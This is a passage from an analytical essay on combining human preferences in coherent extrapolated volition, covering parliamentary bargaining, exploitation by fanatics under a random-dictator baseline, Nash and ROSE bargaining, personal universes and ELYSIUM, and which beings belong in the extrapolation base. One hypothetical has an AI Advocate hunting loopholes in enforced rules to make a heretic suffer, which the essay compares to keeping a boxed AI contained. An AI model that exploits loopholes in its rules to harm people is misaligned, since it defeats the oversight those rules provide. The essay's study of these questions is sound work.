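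The designer must also decide how much to put into one vote. If the parliament voted on the animals and the Moon separately and ignored the connection, the groups couldn't trade. Separate votes can also cycle, as they did in the valley. Newberry and Ord accept that one vote on everything would solve both problems, but think it would be far too complicated for a person to work through. A superintelligence might be able to handle such a vote.

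### Paying the fanatics

Thomas Cederborg described the model's most serious flaw in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023). In his scenario, the delegates hold a single vote on what AI to build next. He assumes they represent people perfectly, so the flaw can't come from faulty extrapolation.

A few people in his thought experiment are fanatics who regard everyone else as heretics and want heretics to suffer as much as possible. This is a hostile preference, which means they want others to fare badly for its own sake and not as a bargaining tactic. The fanatics' delegates plan to vote for the maximum punishment. All the delegates believe in the lottery, so the heretics' delegates think the maximum punishment might win.

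The heretics' delegates can remove the chance of the maximum punishment only by offering the fanatics something better than a small chance of it. The fanatics would accept a lesser punishment if it were nearly certain. Fear of the maximum punishment therefore leads the heretics' delegates to vote for the lesser one, which wins easily. No lottery takes place, and the maximum punishment never had any real chance of winning.

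The lesser punishment can still be severe. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates a million billion minds for each heretic and torments them for a million billion years. It designs these minds so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible. The heretics would still agree to this if a superintelligence could think of something far worse, and Cederborg considers it very safe to assume that it could.

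Less extreme people would gain from the same rule. In a later discussion, Cederborg described a man who wants everyone else punished but would settle for a larger share of resources or more say over distant galaxies. The more he hates people, the larger the bonus he can demand. Cederborg also argued that heretics willing to convert could save themselves by converting and voting to punish those who refuse.

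He also gave an example about animals. Two activists say they oppose all suffering, but only one does. The other mainly wants people to have the right morals, and would want them punished if they still ate meat after learning the facts. Nobody can tell the two apart in ordinary politics, but in the parliament the punitive activist would have far more power than a large number of activists who simply wanted to help animals. A movement's influence would therefore come mostly from its cruellest members, who might use it to punish meat-eaters.

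### Yudkowsky's arithmetic

Yudkowsky accepted the objection in the note he added to the Arbital article in 2023, and gave a numerical example. Suppose that 1 per cent of people want to create Hell for everyone but themselves. The other 99 per cent value Heaven at 1, Nothing at 0 and Hell at −100.

The result depends on the negotiation baseline, which is what the bargainers assume they will get if they reach no agreement. The belief in a lottery creates a random-dictator baseline, in which one randomly chosen participant would decide everything. Newberry and Ord avoid the term "random dictator" for their own method because the delegates bargain first, so the winning vote may be for a compromise. But the compromise depends on what the delegates expect without one. In Yudkowsky's example, the 99 per cent expect

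0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

This is worse for the 99 per cent than having nothing, so they would rather give the hostile group every resource than risk going without an agreement. In Yudkowsky's words, the hostile 1 per cent "can steal the entire future".

More generally, if Hell is h times as bad as Heaven is good, the lottery has negative expected value for the others once the hostile share of the population exceeds 1/(h + 1). That threshold is just under 1 per cent when h is 100, and about 8,000 people out of eight billion when h is a million. A smaller group can still demand something. If 0.1 per cent are hostile and h is 100, the lottery is worth 0.899 of Heaven's value to the others, so they would give up about a tenth of that value to avoid it.

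The calculation assumes that the 99 per cent all want the same Heaven. If they don't, they are easier to exploit. For example, if each of them would get only half of Heaven's value on average when another ordinary person decided everything, their expectation without a deal would fall to about −0.5.

A reader of Cederborg's post suggested a gentler example in which five people, one of them a sadist, bargain over cake and spanking. Suppose an equal slice of cake is worth 1 to each of the other four, and being spanked is worth −5. If a random person decides, each of the four expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so they would let the sadist eat the whole cake to avoid being spanked.

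Yudkowsky agreed that this was "more-than-sufficient reason not to start from random-dictator". He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the flaw, possibly including himself, wasn't smart enough to implement CEV.

Bostrom's original model had the same flaw, but it mattered less there. Cederborg observes in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that someone who is unsure about ethics would hardly take seriously a moral theory that calls for another moral theory to suffer. But among billions of people, some almost certainly want to hurt others.

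### Are the numbers realistic?

Some readers thought the example depended on unrealistic preferences. One compared it to Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss determines a decision. He argued that real people's preferences have a floor. If the lesser punishment is already close to that floor, the heretics have little reason to choose it over a small chance of the maximum punishment.

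Cederborg accepted that the lesser punishment would lose in that case. But he thought a superintelligence trying to horrify a particular person could go far beyond any torment that person could understand, so the two punishments wouldn't be close. He also pointed out that one person in a hundred, or even one in a thousand, isn't a tiny probability like those in Pascal's mugging. A floor would limit how much the fanatics could demand, but it wouldn't stop them from getting something.

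Another commenter doubted that Hell must be so much worse than Heaven is good. Evolution may have made extreme pain stronger than extreme pleasure, but artificial minds designed for happiness might feel both equally strongly. If Hell were only as bad as Heaven is good, the 99 per cent would expect 0.98 without a deal, and a hostile 1 per cent could demand very little. He also guessed that no one's extrapolated volition would be fanatical in this way, though he wasn't very confident about any of this. The problem disappears if nobody's would be, but if even a few thousand people's would, its seriousness depends on how bad a superintelligence could make things.

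A third suggestion was to let everyone leave any outcome they didn't consent to, by suicide if necessary. They could also have others' memories of them erased, so that nobody could wish them harm. Cederborg replied that the fanatics object to heresy on principle and would still want heretics punished even if they remembered no individual heretic. A heretic's exit also wouldn't protect the minds created to hurt that heretic.

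### Removing the lottery

The simplest fix is to tell the delegates truthfully that the option with the most votes will win. A hostile 1 per cent would then have nothing to bargain with. But a solid majority would again be certain to win and could do whatever it liked to everyone else, so the ninety would keep both their cheap meat and the Moon.

A designer could instead keep the lottery but exclude any option with less than, say, 5 per cent of the votes. That would stop the hostile 1 per cent, but it would also take away the bargaining power of every harmless minority of that size, and a hostile 6 per cent could still make demands.

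Another proposal keeps the random-dictator baseline but lets delegates vote only for Pareto improvements. Cederborg argues, as he did about individual vetoes, that this would leave them with nothing to vote on.

### Changing the baseline

Economists have a standard method for choosing a fair agreement from a given baseline, which the mathematician John Nash devised for bargaining between people. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply it to moral theories. With people in place of theories, the machine would choose the outcome that maximises

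(u₁ − d₁)^(p₁) × (u₂ − d₂)^(p₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^(pₙ)

Here uᵢ is the outcome's value to bargainer i, dᵢ is the baseline's value to them, and pᵢ is their share of the total weight. Each bracket is one bargainer's gain from the agreement, and nobody may end up below their baseline.

The formula needs no shared scale. If X in the valley multiplied all his numbers by ten, the product for every outcome would grow by the same factor, so the ranking would stay the same. People with identical preferences can also be treated as one bargainer whose weight is the sum of theirs, which makes the formula easy to apply to Yudkowsky's example.

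Suppose the hostile 1 per cent value Hell at 1, Heaven at 0, and running the universe for themselves without creating Hell at 0.5. That last outcome leaves the others with nothing. The two sides can also agree on a lottery between outcomes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss several possible baselines, including each side's worst available outcome, a random dictator, and doing nothing. The table shows the hostile group's chance of running the universe under the Nash solution. In the last column, both sides value the baseline at 0.

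| Hell is this many times as bad as Heaven is good | Baseline: each side's worst outcome | Baseline: random dictator | Baseline: nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 2% | 1% |
| 100 | 100% | 3% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 12% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 1% |

With Yudkowsky's figures and a random-dictator baseline, the hostile group gets a 3 per cent chance instead of the entire future. His calculation shows the worst deal the others would accept, but the hostile group would accept much less than everything, because without a deal it has only a 1 per cent chance of getting its Hell. The Nash solution falls between these limits and gives most of the gains to the larger group.

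This protection fails once Hell is about 9,800 times as bad as Heaven is good. The others then start from such a low baseline that almost any agreement is an enormous gain for them. Losing Heaven reduces that gain by only about a hundredth, so the product barely falls when the hostile group takes everything. Using each side's worst outcome as the baseline is even more dangerous, because the others then start from the certainty of Hell.

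Using an empty universe as the baseline removes the advantage completely, at least in this example. The hostile group gets a share equal to its numbers, however terrible its wishes are. But this works only because the group likes an empty universe no better than Heaven. People who like the default outcome regain the advantage they had under a veto. If the group valued an empty universe at 0.2, because it would contain no happy heretics, its chance of running the universe would rise to about 41 per cent. If it valued an empty universe above 0.5, no agreement would leave both sides better off than the baseline.

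The choice of baseline therefore matters as much as the choice of bargaining rule. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that, for moral theories, there is no obvious fact about what would happen without an agreement, because the theories aren't literally negotiating. CEV's delegates would be imaginary too, so the designer would have to choose the baseline.

The two philosophers tentatively conclude that, for moral uncertainty, bargaining is inferior to at least one version of adding up values across theories. One of their concerns is that the result of bargaining depends on how decisions are grouped. In their example, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend a million dollars on homeless people or on preventing human extinction. She is evenly divided between utilitarianism, which cares mainly about extinction, and common-sense morality, which cares mainly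 about not killing. If she uses the Nash method on each decision separately, she tosses a coin for each. If she uses it on both together, she can reach a compromise in which she lets two die and spends the money on preventing extinction. As in the example of the animals and the Moon, the best trades can be missed when decisions are made separately.

### Threats and sincere hatred

Someone who makes a tactical threat doesn't want to carry it out. A kidnapper, for example, may want only the ransom and not want to hurt the hostage. A machine that could read people's preferences would detect this, and could base the bargaining on what the kidnapper really wants. It couldn't dismiss Cederborg's fanatics in this way, because they really do want the punishment.

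Threat-resistant bargaining is meant to make threats unprofitable. Under some older methods, people get better deals by becoming better at hurting others, so someone with a torture machine can demand more by threatening to use it. The ROSE value, a newer proposal, is the average of the results when players take the initiative in different orders. The agreed payoffs don't change if each player receives a button that destroys some of another player's payoff without benefiting whoever presses it.

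The ROSE value doesn't eliminate every reward for threats. Suppose Alice could gain $10 by doing something that would cost Bob $100. Under a method that rewards threats, she might get most of the $100 for holding back. Under the ROSE value, Bob pays her the $10 she would give up, however large his loss would be. Its inventor proved that it is the only threat-resistant solution in a simple two-player case, but suspected that it still wasn't resistant enough in general. A later candidate was more resistant but also needed more work.

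A sincere fanatic is in Alice's position, because he would give up something he values by leaving the heretics alone. A ROSE-like rule would tie his reward to how much he values their suffering, so he couldn't get more by thinking of a crueller punishment that he wanted no more than the original one. But he would still get some reward, and the rule would need a common unit, like money, to measure how much he wanted them to suffer. That brings back the problem of comparing the strength of different people's preferences.

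Commenters disagreed about whether someone who wants to hurt others should get anything for it. One of Cederborg's critics thought that nobody should gain from trying to hurt others, and that a parliament that rewards such wishes must be badly designed. In the discussion of the ROSE value, someone else defended Alice's $10, arguing that if she has found an action that benefits her, it is reasonable for Bob to pay her not to take it. He also imagined a homeowner who can make a burglar worse off for breaking in. This is a kind of threat, and a rule that ignored it would help burglars.

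The homeowner's case is convincing because he is defending something he already has, whereas the fanatic isn't defending anything of his own. Unlike Alice, who can carry out her action without Bob's help, the fanatic can't punish all the heretics himself. He can threaten them only because the design requires everyone's delegates to assume that the AI might punish the heretics on his behalf. Removing that assumption would leave him with every power he had before the AI existed.

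Rewarding sincere hatred while ignoring bluffs could also encourage groups to teach hatred. If people knew about the rule before the machine examined their minds, a group could gain influence by raising its children to sincerely hate outsiders, although extrapolation might undo the teaching. Cederborg's own fix avoids rewarding hatred by filtering out certain preferences about other people before the delegates bargain.

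## What happens if everyone gets a separate share of the future?

The delegates had to bargain because they were choosing one future for everybody. Under shared allocation, a designer divides resources or territory so that each person decides what happens in their own share. In the valley example, X, Y and Z couldn't settle on one project by voting. With a valley each, they could all have their first choice: X could plant the forest, Y could build the observatory and Z could build the town. Nobody would have to work out whether X cares more than Z.

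This works only if there are enough valleys for everyone and people don't mind what happens in the other valleys. If Z's town is next to Y's observatory, the town's lights will spoil Y's view of the stars. More distance would solve that problem, but it wouldn't help if X can't bear the thought of anyone cutting down a forest anywhere.

Supporters of division expect few cases like X's. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, an online discussion of what people should do with an advanced AI, includes the argument that the universe is extremely rich in resources and people's non-moral preferences tend to concern their own lives, so most clashes would disappear if people could live different sorts of lives.

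### A universe for each person

In *Personal Universes*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) proposes the most extreme form of division. He splits the problem of aligning an AI with humanity into learning each person's values, combining them, and building a system that acts on the result. He assumes that someone will work out how to learn the values, and he proposes to skip combining them.

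A superintelligence would run a simulated universe for each person that the occupant couldn't distinguish from the physical world, and would keep adjusting it to fit that person's extrapolated volition. The occupant could be a software copy of a mind, or a living person with robots looking after their body. Yampolskiy cites an estimate by Nick Bostrom that our supercluster of galaxies has enough energy for trillions of such universes. Even one trillion would be 125 for each of eight billion people.

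An occupant could be a king, a slave or a villain, and the universe wouldn't have to be fair or free of suffering. People could visit one another's universes and pick up new values. Those who agreed on a set of values could also live together. The shared universe would suit each of them less well than a private one, so Yampolskiy adds a "divorce" option. He also points out that if one of these AIs failed, it would ruin one simulated universe and leave the rest of humanity unharmed.

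Yampolskiy says little about ground rules. He describes the other inhabitants of a simulation as philosophical zombies, which behave like people but feel nothing, but he sets no rule to stop a villain from creating victims who do feel. Another superintelligence would act as an "operating system" outside the simulations and divide up the computing power. He acknowledges that people with extreme preferences might try to sabotage other people's universes, but he leaves security to future work, including how to protect the computers that run the simulations. The outer superintelligence would still need a goal and a set of rules that apply to everyone, so a smaller version of the aggregation problem remains.

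### ELYSIUM

*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) gives ground rules a larger role. The name stands for "Extrapolated voLitions Yielding Separate Individualized Utopias for Mankind". An AI called an Advocate represents each person and works out what that person's utopia should contain. People may pool their resources and live together.

The baseline rules forbid unwanted torture, even if the torturer enjoys it, and using a utopia as a weapon. An Advocate may create new minds only if those minds enthusiastically consent to their own creation. Roko gave few details of the rules because he thought the details would distract from the main idea. He suggested that the rules could come from an AI-assisted negotiation when the system is set up.

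Thomas Cederborg replied that such a negotiation needs a baseline, and that a reasonable-sounding one can hide a serious flaw, as the random-dictator baseline did for years. The participants would also have to agree on the size of the shares. Roko expects division to turn most human conflict into an easier negotiation over how much each person gets. Another commenter thought a superintelligence could impose equal computing budgets instead. Either way, humanity or the AI's designers must make at least one decision for everyone before people can take their separate shares.

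### Why Yudkowsky would not start with individuals

In 2004, Yudkowsky considered giving each person's extrapolated volition control over that person alone. He thought this might make sense as a final arrangement, but he rejected it as an initial dynamic because he saw the move from collective to individual control as a "one-way hatch". A collective process could later divide the future into separate shares. But if people started with separate shares, the machine would consult each person only about their own share, so no one could revise the rules between them and any mistake in those rules would last forever.

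One of those rules defines who counts as an individual. With a collective start, humanity's combined volition could later extend citizenship to chimpanzees, whereas an individual start would require the programmers to get the definition right on the first try.

In Yudkowsky's example, such a mistake could mean that infants never become adult humans. If everyone gets a separate share, the parents' hopes for a child count only if the infant's own extrapolated volition takes them into account, so the machine might give the infant a private universe.

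Yudkowsky didn't claim to know that this would be wrong. A thirty-second-century civilisation might see no reason to interfere, or humanity might insist that a six-year-old grow into an eighteen-year-old before deciding where to go from there. He objected that starting with separate shares would settle the question in advance, simply because of how the programmers had built the system.

A libertarian reader told Yudkowsky that people should have power over themselves but not over others. Yudkowsky replied that choosing libertarianism on behalf of all humanity also imposes something on people. He would have started with individual control if people could later move from it to collective control but not back.

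The hatch is less one-sided than Yudkowsky suggests. Owners of separate shares could change a rule if they all agreed, although one refusal among eight billion would stop them. A designer could let 90 per cent of owners amend the rules, but that would be a collective voting rule that gave them power over the other 10 per cent. A collective start can also lead to irreversible decisions, for example if Yudkowsky's selfish 80 per cent took away the minority's votes. Someone who expects to be in that minority might reasonably prefer fixed rules that protect her to flexible rules that other people control.

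### Preferences about the whole world

Yampolskiy claims that personal universes are strictly better for everyone except those who want the system to serve other people less well. Taken literally, this exception covers both a sadist who wants his neighbours to suffer and a neighbour who wants to stop him from tormenting the inhabitants of his own universe, since she wants the system to serve the sadist less well.

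The commenter under the Arbital article who doubted that wealth would end conflict was thinking of people like this neighbour, who care about more than their own lives. The commenter wrote that for an altruist who adds up everyone's interests, preferences about the world at large are the ones that really matter.

Roko agreed that preferences about other people's lives cause difficulties, but argued that in the real world they are weaker than the direct wish to have "your own volcano lair all to yourself". Most people do spend far more on their own homes than on changing how strangers live, which supports him. But they also have limited money, and their own homes come first. If a thousandth of someone's share is enough to build a perfect volcano lair, that person can spend the rest on influencing strangers. People could then devote a great deal of effort to even a weak preference about how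 others live.

Roko expected people to haggle over what rights they have in other people's utopias, and said he had no fully satisfactory answer. Without these rights, owners could torture the minds they created, which Yudkowsky feared a selfish majority would allow. Animals in a hostile owner's share would be equally unprotected.

### A victim made to order

Cederborg argued that even perfectly enforced ground rules wouldn't protect people from one another. In his example, a new Bob doesn't want to hurt anyone or use his utopia as a weapon. But he wants an ethical AI to build it, and he believes an ethical AI must punish heretics. Steve is a heretic, so Bob's Advocate looks for a way to punish him without breaking the rules.

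Bob's Advocate creates a mind called OldSteve, the person Steve would have become under certain circumstances. Steve regards OldSteve as a version of himself. OldSteve believes he has a moral duty to exist, so he enthusiastically consents to his creation. Nobody tortures him, but he suffers horribly because of how his own mind works. The Advocate can make many slightly different copies of him and keep them alive for a long time. By Steve's own standards, terrible things are happening to him, even though Bob's Advocate has followed every rule.

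Roko replied that this would be a problem only if the Advocates were much more powerful than the AIs that police the rules. Cederborg answered that his story already assumed perfect policing, and that the rules in it don't forbid what the Advocate did. A designer could add a rule against minds like OldSteve, but the Advocate could look for another loophole, including one that no human would find. Cederborg compared this to keeping a clever AI in a box, and argued that if it matters that the AI stays inside, it is better not to build one that wants to get out.

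The police could instead enforce the purpose of the rules. An AI that understood why people object to torture might recognise OldSteve as a victim. But it would have to decide what counts as harm when people disagree. The designer would then need to know whose view of harm the AI should follow, a question that shared allocation was supposed to make less important.

Roko also argued that separation would leave the police with little to do, since very isolated people need few police today and vendettas seldom cross continents. This is a fair point about crimes that depend on living close together, but it doesn't help Steve, because Bob's Advocate creates the suffering entirely inside Bob's share.

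### Consent from created minds

A weakness of the rule about consent is that whoever designs a mind can also design what it will consent to. The mind's agreement is therefore much weaker evidence that its life is good than an ordinary person's would be.

Roko discusses a milder case, in which a man fills his volcano lair with artificial companions. They consent to be there, but their lives aren't the best they could have, since they exist only to keep him company. If a designer banned them, the man would be lonely, and Roko argues that the companions would lose lives they would have enjoyed. He thinks informed consent is the neatest boundary, perhaps with a test of how much of a mind's existence is miserable, which might allow a short spell of sadness but would rule out constant misery.

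For harder cases he turned to *Archipelago*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. In it, a central government lets communities live as they please but requires every child to learn about the other communities and how to leave. A created mind could have the same education and the same right to leave. Cederborg replied that OldSteve doesn't lack information. OldSteve's suffering also comes from his own mind, so he would presumably still suffer if he left. A test for misery would help him more than a right to leave, if it measured how he felt and not just whether someone was hurting him.

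### Blocking knowledge between shares

Roko proposed a "cosmic block", which would let a person stop some or all other utopias from knowing about them, except through a fixed set of tests such as "is torture happening here". He later explained that Bob's Advocate couldn't target Steve because it wouldn't know that Steve existed.

Cederborg had first understood the block as covering only what happens inside a utopia. To hide Steve's existence, the system would have to delete him from the memories of everyone he blocked, along with their conversations about him, even those with people who hadn't blocked them. Two friends who nearly fell out over Steve might no longer know why their friendship had cooled since. The system would then have to extrapolate these people's wishes from minds with large gaps in their memories, which would make a difficult job harder.

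The deletion might not work anyway. Bob's Advocate would still believe in punishing whatever heretics exist, so it would have reason to look for them. Steve has left traces in his family, his workplace and the people he influenced. Advocates would also presumably exchange personal details when their clients were considering living together. The Advocates couldn't design the block for everyone's benefit either, because an Advocate built before the deletion would know about Steve.

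Roko saw another way around his own proposal. Someone who couldn't remember Steve might still want to hurt people like him, and could create an "OldEve" with a similar personality. The real Steve might not see Eve as a version of himself, so the block could spare him some distress, but it wouldn't protect Eve.

### Paying to stop someone

Roko also suggested letting people give up resources to block computations in other people's shares. If one person spends resources on a computation, anyone else may surrender an equal amount to prevent it, and the system then destroys both amounts. A person horrified by something in another share could stop it without attacking ELYSIUM itself. Since both sides lose resources, they would have a strong reason to negotiate first.

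This would work well against a cruelty that many people oppose. Suppose a man spends his entire share on tormenting artificial minds, and a million people object. If each of them gave up a millionth of a share, together they would stop him.

The same arithmetic can be used against harmless people. Cederborg imagined ten people who want long lives but have little use for most of their resources, and who dislike nine others. If all nineteen have equal shares, the ten can surrender nine shares to cancel everything the nine do, including the computations that keep the nine alive. Each of the ten still has a tenth of a share, which is enough for their modest needs.

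The nine could cancel the ten's computations in return, but that wouldn't save them. Each cancellation destroys the same amount on both sides, so the larger group stays one share ahead until the smaller group has nothing. More generally, if everyone starts with an equal share and a majority is determined to ruin everyone else, the results are:

| Attackers, as a share of the group | Resources destroyed | What each attacker has left |
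|---|---|---|
| 51% | 98% | about 4% of a share |
| 10 people out of 19 | about 95% | 10% of a share |
| 55% | 90% | about 18% of a share |
| 99% | 2% | about 99% of a share |

The rule therefore allows a version of majority rule in which the majority must give up resources to persecute someone. This could deter a narrow majority whose members need many resources to satisfy their tastes. It would hardly deter 99 people who dislike one person, since each would lose only about a hundredth of a share.

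In Cederborg's example, a 55 per cent majority destroys 90 per cent of ELYSIUM's resources to ruin everyone else, then uses some of what remains to hurt them. The other 45 per cent would much rather destroy ELYSIUM, although Roko designed the rule so that nobody would have a reason to do so.

Roko answered that a majority prepared to go that far would stop anyone from building ELYSIUM with rules against it. Cederborg thought Roko was confusing people today with their extrapolated volitions. Today's majority is uncoordinated and may not know what its members would want after extrapolation. Stopping the project would also be dangerous, but the majority could hurt the minority afterwards without giving up anything it cared about.

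The ten could also use the rule to control people, by telling each of the nine to change how she lived or lose everything. Roko wanted to ban threats, just as most countries ban protection rackets and set penalties larger than the racketeer could gain. This would work against someone who only wants obedience and would rather not carry out an attack. But Cederborg's group would most like a person to obey, and would rather ruin her for refusing than leave her alone. If the system bans the threat, they can ruin her without making one. Stopping them would take a rule against the attack itself, and that rule would have to distinguish nine harmless people from a man who torments artificial minds.

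### Trading between shares

People who care about each other's shares can sometimes make a deal. Toby Ord calls such a deal "moral trade" when the parties' differing moral views make it possible.

Suppose Z plans to clear an old forest in Z's share and build a town there. Building the town on bare ground elsewhere in the share would take 5 more units of resources. X has never visited the forest but would give up to 20 units to save it. If X gives Z 12 units to move the town, X is 8 units better off and Z is 7 units better off. Any transfer between 5 and 20 units would benefit both of them.

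Roko's rule would change the terms of this deal. X could cancel the original town by surrendering 15 units, which is less than the forest is worth to X. Z would then lose 15 units too and have no town. If Z expects X to do this, Z does better to move the town without compensation, which still saves the forest. As in the bargaining between delegates, the result depends on what would happen without a deal.

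Trade fails when someone refuses every offer. Bob's Advocate believes it has a duty to punish Steve, so it would not accept any number of galaxies in exchange for sparing him. Trade can also fail when both sides are willing to bargain. If X would give up at most 4 units to save the forest, Z still clears the forest, because moving the town takes 5.

A thousand people might each value the forest at a hundredth of a unit. Together they would gain 10 units by saving it, which is more than enough to compensate Z. But each might wait for the others to contribute. Their Advocates could probably arrange a contract that took effect only if enough people joined. Compensating people for giving up cruel plans is riskier, because it brings back the problem of threats.

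The cosmic block would also make trade harder. X can't trade with Z to save a forest that Z has hidden, or check that Z has left it standing. A fixed test could show whether the forest was still there, but only if someone had included the test before the shares were closed.

Trade also gives no direct protection to anyone who owns nothing. If an owner creates a mind in order to hurt it, that mind has no share and can't buy its freedom. Its safety depends on whether outsiders know it exists and will offer enough for the owner to free it.

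## Whose preferences, and which of them, should count?

A mind without a share would do little better under the other rules, because it would have no vote, no veto and no delegate. Anyone outside the extrapolation base, the set of beings whose volitions the machine combines, depends on the goodwill of those inside it. A designer who wants to protect animals could add them to the base. The designer could instead leave the base unchanged and use a preference filter, which removes certain preferences, such as the wish to see others suffer, before the machine combines the rest.

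### Three replies about mammals

CEV's base is all living humans. On Arbital, Yudkowsky gives three replies to people who ask why it doesn't include all mammals.

He first replies that these people could be mistaken about how much mammals matter. If they are right, almost everyone would come to agree with them after enough thought, and humanity's extrapolated volition would then protect mammals or even extrapolate them. If they are wrong, putting mammals in the base might make the mistake permanent.

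The second reply is that caring about animals' welfare doesn't require giving them a say in the future. Extrapolated animals might have very strange preferences. Yudkowsky imagines them outvoting humanity and choosing a world where they rule as God-Emperors over other, suffering animals.

The third reply concerns fairness between humans. People who care about animals can use part of their own influence to protect them, as in the parliamentary model. Yudkowsky says the programmers have no particular reason to side with these people against those who don't care, and he wants to avoid a fight over who rules the world.

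He admits that the first two replies would also allow the project's contributors to leave out the rest of humanity. The contributors might be wrong to include everyone, and if they were right, their own extrapolated volitions would include everyone later. They could also care about strangers' welfare without trusting what strangers would want after extrapolation. His argument therefore depends mostly on the third reply.

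The first reply also assumes that protecting mammals isn't right if humanity's extrapolated volition decides against it. But in his own scenario of a 90 per cent selfish majority, Yudkowsky let the contributors reject humanity's verdict.

### A base of all sentient beings

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Adrià Moret (2023) proposes a sentientist CEV, whose base would contain every present and future being that can have good or bad experiences, including animals and any sentient digital minds. Because nobody can be certain which beings are sentient, Moret would include any with a non-negligible chance of being sentient.

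Moret compares ordinary CEV with a version that extrapolates only men. After enough thought, men might decide to give women's interests equal weight. But they might not, and few people would accept that risk if they could include everyone. Moret thinks the risk is greater for animals, because people tend to care less about beings who are unlike them. He also asks readers to imagine that men had treated women as humans treat animals in factory farms. In that world, anyone would have more reason to fear a men-only CEV.

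The comparison also shows a drawback of Yudkowsky's third reply. In a men-only parliament, men who cared about women would have to give up influence over other matters to protect them. In the earlier example, ten people similarly gave up their votes on the Moon to protect farm animals. Delegates for the animals could have done some of the bargaining.

Yudkowsky includes powerless humans, such as very young children and tribes who have never heard of AI. He argues that they will live in the future that the machine shapes, that their relatives might take offence if it ignored them, and that including them keeps the boundary of who counts simple. Ignoring them would also seem unkind. Much of this reasoning, apart from the point about a simple boundary, also applies to a family's dog. Moret adds that people in earlier centuries would have felt comfortable excluding many powerless humans, so today's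 sense of who obviously belongs is a poor guide.

Far more animals could be at risk in the future than are alive now. Moret suggests that people might spread wildlife to other planets because they enjoy nature, or run detailed simulations of ecosystems for research. Wild animals breed without human help, and digital minds may be easy to copy, so huge numbers of both could suffer even if nobody wanted them to.

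Baum gives the more familiar example of factory farms, which may come to rely on robots to manage livestock. Robots that learned their values only from humans could continue the present mistreatment, or make it worse if the farmhands they replaced had shown some empathy. Robots that also learned from the animals might find ways to treat them better without producing less food. If that proved impossible, they might reduce production or even set the animals free. People who want cheap meat would then lose something, so the choice of base is unsurprisingly controversial.

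### What does an animal want?

To extrapolate a squirrel, the machine would build a detailed model of its mind and work out what that mind would want if it knew more and reasoned better, without changing the real squirrel. Moret argues that if this is possible for humans, it should also be possible for simpler minds.

But a simpler mind may have fewer beliefs to extrapolate from. Extrapolation could remove Fred's plan to kill Steve because Fred already believed that hatred never justified killing. A squirrel has no such beliefs, so what an enhanced squirrel wants might depend mostly on which abilities the designer adds. The same is true of a newborn baby, though, and CEV includes newborns. If this is a good reason to exclude squirrels, Yudkowsky needs another reason to include babies.

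Some animals also want to kill. Moret replies that the victims' desire to avoid suffering would count too, and he expects it to be stronger than almost any other desire. He adds in an online comment that the machine would follow animals' extrapolated desires, which may differ from their current ones. This second reply is of limited help because Moret accepts that nobody knows what an extrapolated squirrel would want, and an extrapolated wolf is no easier to predict. It is safer to assume only that a being in agony wants it to stop.

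A designer could instead let someone speak for the animals. Baum points out that cows and frogs can't answer questionnaires. Scientists can watch their behaviour and scan their brains, but humans must still guess what the results mean. Where direct evidence isn't enough, Baum suggests a proxy who states the views the absent being would have, much as a trusted associate may vote for someone who can't attend a meeting.

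A vet, a farmer and an animal-rights activist would probably give different accounts of what a hen wants. If people chose the hen's proxy by majority vote, an indifferent majority could pick the farmer. A designer could tell the proxy to consider only the hen's welfare, which would rule out any demand to become God-Emperor. But the designer would then have to decide what is good for a hen, including whether a long, dull life is better than a short, free one.

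### The problem of numbers

If animals are added to the base, the designer still has to decide how much each should count. Suppose there are ten animals for every human. If every animal and human has equal weight, humans hold about 9 per cent of the total. If each animal has a hundredth of a human's weight, humans hold about 91 per cent. The designer has to choose these weights before anyone votes, and the choice could matter as much as the decision to include animals.

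Digital minds make the problem harder because a computer could copy them quickly. Baum warns that AIs with votes could easily outnumber every biological population. He thinks excluding them merely because they would win would arguably be unjust, and compares this with South African apartheid.

Moret proposes that the machine always follow the combined volition of the beings who exist at the time, including new beings once its actions have brought them into existence. He rejects the simpler alternative of satisfying whoever would exist after each action, because the machine could then create vast numbers of digital minds with easily satisfied wishes and ignore everyone else.

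Under Moret's rule, the existing members of the base decide which minds to create, knowing that the new minds' wishes will also count. If an action created minds that suffered terribly, the machine would count their wishes as soon as they existed and would almost certainly stop the suffering.

However, the rule leaves existing minorities exposed. Suppose 51 people in a group of 100 want to hurt the other 49. Under majority rule, they could vote to create 4,800 minds that share their wishes. The 49 would then make up 1 per cent of the base, so a later switch to proportional vetoes would hardly help them. An aggregation rule that protected the minority before the expansion would have to restrict who could join.

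Moret's case for a sentientist CEV, one that includes every sentient being, applies most clearly if designers can build it successfully and without conflict. He doesn't conclude that they should definitely try, because the attempt carries risks. A machine that valued digital minds but failed to recognise their pain might create enormous numbers of suffering ones. An error that reversed the machine's goal would also be worse if the goal included every sentient being. And if powerful people strongly preferred ordinary CEV, pressing for the broader version could cause a backlash that left animals worse off.

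### Why equal weight for living humans?

Yudkowsky defends including everyone in the base as something people can agree on before they know the result. If Alice wants the machine to follow her volition and Bob wants it to follow his, Carol has no obvious reason to favour either, but all three could settle on extrapolating everyone's volition. Yudkowsky calls this a Schelling point, an option that stands out enough for people to converge on it.

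He leaves out the dead, even those who contributed to AI, because they can't object and the living could later decide to include them. He leaves out intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe for similar reasons, and adds that some might have values as alien as a parasitic wasp's.

The commenter under the Arbital article who compared CEV with a well-meaning dictatorship doubts that any one agreement stands out so clearly. The commenter imagines five people who each propose a different base or weighting:

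- Alice wants equal weight for every living person.
- Bob wants equal weight for every creature that the machine can plausibly extrapolate.
- Carol, who is rich, wants to weight people by their present influence.
- Dennis, who is old-fashioned, wants to include all humans who have ever lived.
- Evelyn, who has many children, wants to include the people who would have lived in future generations.

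The commenter also argues that if the aim is to prevent conflict, the natural approach is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to defect. Equal weight gives almost every researcher, investor and regulator a reason to defect, since each would lose most of the influence they have now.

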